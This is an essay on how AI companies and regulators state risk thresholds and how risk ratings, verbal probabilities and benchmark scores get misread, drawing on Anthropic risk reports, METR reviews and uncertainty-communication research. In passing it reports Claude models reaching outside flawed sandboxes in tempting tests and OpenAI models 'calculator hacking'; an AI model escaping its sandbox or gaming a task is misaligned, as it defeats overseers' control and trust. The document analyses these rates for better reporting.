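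In the assessment, every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its *risk tolerance*, the maximum likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 75 per cent on governance, but only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes tolerances. Companies could therefore improve their oversight a lot by copying each other, but would find few good examples of how to state an acceptable risk.

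Vague limits also make frameworks harder to enforce. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. A regulator could fairly easily show that a company had skipped a promised test, but would find it much harder to prove that the company had let a risk become "unacceptable" if the framework never defined the word.

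*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability tests can imply a risk tolerance that no one has stated. In the invented table, a company that required safeguards only above 16 hours, rather than above four, would accept an added risk of 3 in 10,000 rather than 0.8 in 10,000. If it published only the number of hours, readers would not know that it had accepted the higher risk.

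Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley recommend estimating both the likelihood and the severity of harm, comparing each risk with a suitable base case, and leaving a margin of safety. They add qualitative assessments because numerical estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes may cover a very broad range. They suggest thresholds for some outcomes but say they do not draw explicit red lines, so companies and governments would have to choose most of the limits.

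### The EU's code of practice

European law uses a third kind of threshold, the amount of computation used in training, as a first filter. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. The amount of computation is a poor measure of danger, but developers can calculate it before training. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of these models can show they meet their duties by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

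The final code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, companies must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must base the tiers on capabilities and may add other measures, such as risk estimates or the model's propensities. They must also explain how using the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

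The code separately requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can give ranges of percentages and losses in euros, or a word such as "moderate". This approach is close to what Koessler and colleagues advise, which is to focus on capabilities and use risk estimates as support, but the code does not require a risk threshold. It sets no maximum probability for any of the four risks, and a company can sign it without stating one.

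### What "low" refers to

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. The rating does not correspond to any single test result, such as the model's 3.1 per cent rate in the weakened sandboxes. Anthropic's overall rating in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that year also took account of monitoring, security controls and audits of the model's behaviour. A model with worrying test results could therefore still get a reassuring rating if the company trusted its safeguards.

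The ratings go back to a 2025 pilot report on two earlier models. Anthropic assessed the risk that a misaligned model would act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions. Anthropic thus explains one vague term with another, and specifies the kind of event but not how likely it is or over what period. It would also be hard to establish afterwards that an action had contributed substantially to a catastrophe years later.

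Verbal ratings at least rank risks. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, so it evidently thought the risk had grown. Readers can't tell whether the risk had doubled or increased a hundredfold. If "low" covered risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per year, a new model could be 50 times as dangerous as its predecessor and keep the same rating.

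The August report gives the reasoning behind its ratings in a 186-page breakdown of the risks. Outside reviewers can examine that reasoning and reject it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for the risk from automated research, partly because the evidence from staff surveys was weak.

How much a review adds depends on what the reviewers could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so they could find gaps in its argument but couldn't check the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

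METR had much more access for its review of the section on automated research, and it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. But two organisations that agree on "low" may have different probabilities in mind. If one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000, they may not notice that their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also includes a number in one of its thresholds. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can meet this threshold in two ways. It could have a model capable of replacing all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the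 doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public report understated the acceleration.

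Anthropic's sentence was true of its central estimate, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. But "less than two" didn't show how close the estimate was to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The gap of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and it matters only because the policy sets the threshold at two.

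In such cases, the company needs a threshold and a rule for how likely it must be that the threshold has been crossed before the company acts. Suppose its researchers consider every factor from 1.5 to 2.3 equally likely. Their central estimate is 1.9, but there is a 37.5 per cent chance that the true factor is above the threshold of two. A company that acts when it has more likely than not crossed the threshold would wait, while one that acts at a 10 per cent chance would already have started.

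The uncertainty was still large in the autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. One combined benchmark score implied a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", a summary that leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

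The comparison also depends on the baseline. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase by October. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. Anthropic would then be progressing twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Zinner reports that the policy compares progress with both the expected pace without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace before such help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, focused on the second baseline and concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

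On 9 November Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected "from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

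One good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for them may act too late. Anthropic has admitted that it previously failed to notice a significant acceleration in time. But outsiders can check observations more easily than forecasts, especially when the forecasts are unpublished. Zinner points out that the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted evidence. A statement such as "at least 2.5 times the baseline rate by June 2027" would let people judge the forecast later.

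Meeting the threshold does not mean that disaster has reached a particular probability. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July and still agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. METR aptly called it an "early warning threshold". Anthropic's plans for this stage under the policy include recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems. Anthropic distinguishes its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

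### Should the limit be a number?

A practical advantage of capability thresholds is that outsiders can often repeat the tests. If a company says its model solves fewer than half of a set of tasks, another team can run the model on them. This advantage shrinks when the capability is hard to measure or the evidence is secret, as the dispute over Anthropic's factor of two shows. Even if the capability is measured perfectly, the threshold doesn't specify how much risk the company will tolerate just below it.

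A risk threshold sets how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that it can help companies spend their safety budgets consistently and make it harder to decide that a risk is acceptable only after learning how large it is. It also leaves room for better safeguards, because it limits the harm without prescribing how to prevent it.

The main objection to a strict numerical limit is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. A limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates, and small changes in method can decide whether a company meets it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, and three equally credible estimates of the risk are 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The median just meets the limit, but the mean is 3.7 in 10,000, almost four times the limit. A company that could choose between the median and the mean after seeing the results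 could pass by choosing the median.

It would help to fix the method in advance and have someone independent make the estimates. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, which seems right, since most of the people exposed to the risk have no say in a company's decisions. But none of these changes would make the estimates accurate. For now, a numerical limit is probably best used indirectly, as a published reason for setting a capability threshold at a particular level.

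Even a rough number could then make it harder to weaken a standard quietly. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had softened their commitments over time without a clear justification. If the company in the invented example had a published limit of 1 in 10,000 and moved its threshold for safeguards from four hours to 16, it would have to explain the change, either by giving new evidence that such models are less dangerous than it had thought or by admitting that it now accepts more risk.

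## How readers take the numbers, and how to report them

When a company publishes a limit of 1 in 10,000 or a rating of "low", readers can misunderstand it even if it is accurate. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether calibrating a model's predictions changes how people act on them.

In their first experiment, 150 American online workers each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. After each forecast they learned whether it had rained and rated their trust in the system. In the second, 175 workers played loan officers. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. They earned up to 10 cents for each good decision. The researchers divided the workers in each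 experiment among five versions of the predictions, so only 30 people in the first and 35 in the second saw each version.

Calibration cut the average gap between predictions and outcomes from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. It made no clear difference to people's trust or to how closely their decisions followed the predictions.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because an average error of 8.9 points changes the expected number of rainy days in 20 by less than two, which is hard to tell from luck. The researchers also used correlation to measure how closely people followed the predictions. If someone answers 1 to a 10 per cent forecast and 5 to a 90 per cent forecast, their answers correlate highly with the forecasts whether they take 90 per cent to mean nine days in ten or just "probably". The experiments therefore show how closely people followed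 the numbers, but not what they thought the numbers meant.

Another version did change people's decisions. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. If they act on a stated 90 per cent as though it were 80, a system can display 90 when the calibrated figure is 80. Decisions followed these adjusted predictions most closely in both experiments, although in the loan experiment the advantage over adjusting the uncalibrated model's predictions could have been due to chance.

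With this adjustment, it would rain on only 80 per cent of the days marked 90, so a journalist who copied the displayed number would publish a wrong probability. The method might suit a screen that helps one person make one decision, but not a published estimate of risk. The number that best helps someone decide is not always the actual probability of the event. Nizri and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI's advice was shown with more confidence than was warranted.

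### Words with numbers beside them

Changing the wording can have a larger effect. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed eight statements from American intelligence reports to 924 volunteers, about half of them Australian. Each statement contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and the volunteers gave the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant. The researchers mainly measured how far this range overlapped with the official range for the phrase. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5 to 20 per cent. If a volunteer answers 1 to 15 per cent, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 per cent.

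Average agreement was 32 per cent when readers saw only the words and 66 per cent when the official range followed in brackets. A link to a table of definitions helped much less, and so did a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word. In an earlier survey that Wintle and colleagues describe, people opened the linked table only one time in eight. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the EU's food safety agency (EFSA), similarly reports that providing a conversion table reduced misreading only slightly.

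Agreement was far from complete even when the sentence included the answer, and it was lowest for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which safety reports often need. These words also call for caution because official bodies define them differently. The table compares the definitions used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, with those used by the American intelligence agencies.

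| Term | IPCC | American intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

A 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the scale US intelligence analysts use and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. Neither scale is much use for rare catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 1 in 100 down to zero, and the lowest range on the intelligence scale goes no lower than 1 per cent. A company that wants to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 therefore has to give the number.

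### Keeping confidence apart from likelihood

The IPCC also separates how likely something is from how good the evidence is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines *likelihood* as a probability and *confidence* as a judgement of the evidence and of how far experts agree. For example, someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads gives heads a 50 per cent chance, and someone who has never seen the coin might do the same, but the first person has much better evidence.

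The note states that "confidence should not be interpreted probabilistically". It also tells writers not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. Frey and Osborne's classifier had the same problem in effect, since it could give an occupation 0.5 for being unlike any of the 70 labelled ones.

A statement's precision should depend on what its writers know. If they know the direction of an effect but have little idea of its size, the note advises them to state their confidence and leave out the probability. This advice would have suited SaferAI's pilot panel, whose two groups disagreed about how much AI would help criminals.

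American intelligence analysts have a stricter rule. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203, bans them from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst might write that one country will probably invade another tomorrow, then say in a new sentence that the agency has moderate confidence in this judgement, and why.

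The rule seems not to have solved the problem. A 2024 research paper by the National Intelligence University, based on information up to April 2019, concludes that the changes "did not curtail the confusion or discord". Agencies used different criteria for confidence, and analysts still disagreed about how it differed from likelihood. The paper reviews guidance and internal discussion but doesn't test readers, so it can't show whether people would have been more confused without the rule.

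Part of the difficulty is that the two judgements are related. The paper calls it nonsensical, for example, for an analyst to say that an invasion is almost certain but that they have low confidence in that judgement. If the evidence is poor, the analyst has no good reason to be almost certain.

IPCC authors also confuse confidence with likelihood. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked them what probabilities they would attach to combinations of the official terms. The table shows how often their answers fell within the IPCC's definition.

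| Combination | Ranges within the official definition |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The authors gave ranges closer to 50 per cent when a likelihood term came with "medium confidence", although under the official rules the confidence level should not have changed them. They treated something "very unlikely" with medium confidence as more probable than something "very unlikely" with high confidence. The survey always presented the two terms together, so it does not test the American rule of putting them in separate sentences. But most newspaper readers would probably make the same mistake, since even experts who work with the definitions do.

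### What medical researchers must disclose

Doctors have used prediction models for decades, and their journals have developed detailed rules for reporting them. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for studies that predict an illness or another outcome. Researchers must define the outcome and the period it covers. If somebody has to judge whether the outcome occurred, the researchers must describe that person's qualifications. They must also say whether the model produces probabilities or classes, and explain any cut-off.

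These rules would have required Frey and Osborne to describe the people who labelled the occupations, justify the 0.7 cut-off, and either give a time period for the labels or state that they had none. Researchers who change the balance of positive and negative cases in their training data must also explain why and say whether they recalibrated the model afterwards, because the change alters the base rate.

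The checklist is weaker on calibration than its purpose might suggest, because it gives calibration as one example of the performance measures researchers should report. A study that explained its choice of measures and reported only an AUC could arguably comply. Collins and colleagues also point out that the checklist doesn't measure quality, so a fully reported model can still be badly calibrated.

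Specialists chose the checklist's items through two rounds of surveys (170 and 200 respondents) and a meeting. They also consulted patients and the public. This process provides good evidence of what people think they need to know about a model, but it did not test whether doctors interpret a prediction more accurately after reading a paper that follows the checklist.

### Guidance on reporting AI evaluations

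Rules for AI evaluations are much newer. In January 2026, the American standards agency NIST published a draft called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims, state their uncertainty and avoid generalising beyond what the benchmark covers.

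In a February statistical report on what benchmark scores estimate, NIST distinguished a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy", meaning its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions that the benchmark represents. If a model always answers the same 30 of 40 questions correctly, its accuracy on those 40 is exactly 75 per cent, but its accuracy on similar questions remains uncertain because another 40 might be harder. Neither figure is the probability of an event outside the test.

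The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, followed in July with a guide for independent evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring and to consider whether the test should predict a real-world outcome or measure an abstract concept. It also recommends checking automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, which would give evaluators the error rates they need to correct for the automated scorer's mistakes.

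The guide does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes propensity tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much AI helps people, which are the tests most likely to produce a percentage that sounds like a chance of harm. It mentions that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that results hold under real-world conditions. A developer who has signed the code therefore has a formal reason to explain how a test relates to actual use.

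All of this guidance appeared in 2026, and some of it is still changing. NIST (2026) released a further draft on AI testing in August and took comments until October. It is too early to expect the guidance to have much effect on how the public understands AI test results. The best evidence that a reporting rule changes readers' understanding is still the experiment with numbers in brackets.

### A reporting list

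An author who publishes a score can prevent many misreadings by answering seven questions:

1. What did somebody score, who or what assigned the score, and what question were they answering?
2. What did anyone check the number against, such as expert labels or recorded events?
3. Does the number refer to an event? If so, which event, in what population, over what period and under what conditions?
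4. What was the base rate in the data, and what is it where people will use the number?
5. How much does the result change with another reasonable cut-off or judge?
6. What further assumptions lead from the score to the event, and what supports each one?
7. What sentence may a headline fairly use?

The first five questions overlap with the medical checklist. The sixth is for numbers such as exposure scores and attack success rates, which need further steps before anyone can draw conclusions about harm from them. "Nobody has estimated this" is an acceptable and useful answer. To answer the last question, authors have to write the short version themselves, while they still have the details in front of them.

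### Three claims rewritten

Writers can use the list to turn a misleading claim into one the evidence supports. The first claim below is typical of reports on Frey and Osborne's study, the second is close to a headline about Anthropic's sandbox test, and the third uses the invented safety case for a model that might help hackers.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Robots will take 47 per cent of American jobs within 20 years. | A classifier trained on researchers' opinions of 70 occupations gave high automation scores to occupations with 47 per cent of American jobs. The study did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. |
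| AI agents escape 32 per cent of the time without guardrails. | In tests designed to tempt them, recent Claude models reached outside a flawed sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. Anthropic ran them without its products' safeguards. |
| The model is 95 per cent safe. | The developer puts the yearly chance that the model enables a billion-dollar cyberattack at 1 in 10,000. Reviewers are 95 per cent confident in the argument for this figure. Allowing for the chance that it is wrong, they put the risk at about 6 in 10,000. |

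For the jobs claim, the second answer matters most. Frey and Osborne checked the scores against other hand labels, so the reworded claim mentions opinions and drops the 20 years. The fifth answer belongs near the top of any article because the 47 per cent depends heavily on the cut-off. A fair headline would be "Machines could do nearly half of US jobs, researchers' judgements suggest". It has no room for the cut-off, but it keeps "could" and shows whose judgement it was.

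The sandbox claim should be reported with its scenarios, criterion and conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim based on such a rate. A descriptive claim, like the rewritten version, is about what happened in the test. An inferential claim extends the result to a wider set of cases, such as how these models would act in other tempting scenarios, and needs evidence that the scenarios tested represent that set. An evaluative claim, such as that one model is safer than another, also needs a reason to think that the rate measures what people mean by safety. Most readers will take the original headline as a claim about agents in general, although it sounds descriptive. "AI agents tried to leave flawed sandboxes in up to 32% of temptation tests" would be nearly as short and much harder to misread.

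In the safety claim, the original sentence merges confidence in an argument with the probability of harm. The new version states each in its own sentence, following the American intelligence rule. It also gives the combined figure, because few readers could work it out. That figure depends heavily on the assumed risk if the argument is wrong, so the report should state this assumption too. A headline could read "Reviewers put AI cyberattack risk at about 6 in 10,000 a year", which makes clear that the number is the reviewers' degree of belief and not a count of past attacks.

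### If people ignore caveats

A caveat is more likely to work as part of the claim than as a later correction. The caveats that Frey and Osborne and Microsoft's researchers published did not prevent misleading headlines, but both were easy to separate from the numbers. Frey and Osborne put theirs in the limitations section and the conclusion, while the name "probability of computerisation" appeared wherever the scores did. Wintle and colleagues gave the same definitions to every group of readers except one, which got none, and only the readers who saw the definitions inside the sentence did much better. The medical checklist's separate version for abstracts requires the outcome and the period there as well as in the main text.

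Authors can check how a number will be read by copying it with the few words around it and asking what a stranger would think it meant. "Waiters: 94 per cent probability of computerisation" fails because a stranger would take it as a forecast. "Waiters: 0.94 for similarity to jobs that researchers called automatable" is clumsy, but a stranger could at least see that the score depends on the researchers' judgement.

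Better wording won't stop a writer who wants a frightening headline. The volunteers in the experiment were trying to work out what the authors meant, while an editor may be trying to attract readers. But if the paper already includes a fair sentence about the result, an editor has less excuse for inventing another, and a reader who checks the source can see the difference at once.

### Changing the number itself

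Authors could also make a score look less like a probability, most simply by not calling it one. That would have helped with Frey and Osborne's scores, but it isn't always enough. The name of Microsoft's "AI applicability score" doesn't mention probability or risk, and Fortune still treated a high rank as a sign of danger.

Reporting scores on a scale that doesn't run from 0 to 1 would make them harder to misquote directly as probabilities. A classifier already produces a value on such a scale before the logistic function turns it into a score. On that scale, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. A value of 4.6 for telemarketers clearly isn't their probability of losing the job, because a probability can't exceed 1. The occupations stay in the same order, so the scale works just as well for researchers who need only a ranking.

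Reports could also use letters for confidence. In 1976 the American Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the sources, according to a National Intelligence University paper. The agency later dropped the experiment, but letters have an advantage over using words for both, because a reader can't easily mistake a B for a 70 per cent chance. One analyst quoted in the paper suspected that the agencies were trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

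Unfamiliar scales also have drawbacks. Few people know whether 2.2 is high, so newspapers would probably translate it into "high risk", and a verbal label can be as misleading as a percentage. An unfamiliar scale would also hide useful information when a score is a calibrated probability of a stated event, so weather forecasters, for example, should keep using percentages. Neither Nizri and colleagues nor Wintle and colleagues tested such scales, so the argument for them is based on reasoning, not evidence about readers.

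For test results, a count may be better than a percentage. "About 53 of 1,700 tempting scenarios" gives the same rate as Claude Mythos 5.2's 3.1 per cent, but it also includes the scenarios. OpenAI's figure for calculator hacking, 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, has the same advantage. The 35.2 is meaningless without its unit, and an editor is more likely to notice a missing unit than a percentage quoted without its conditions.
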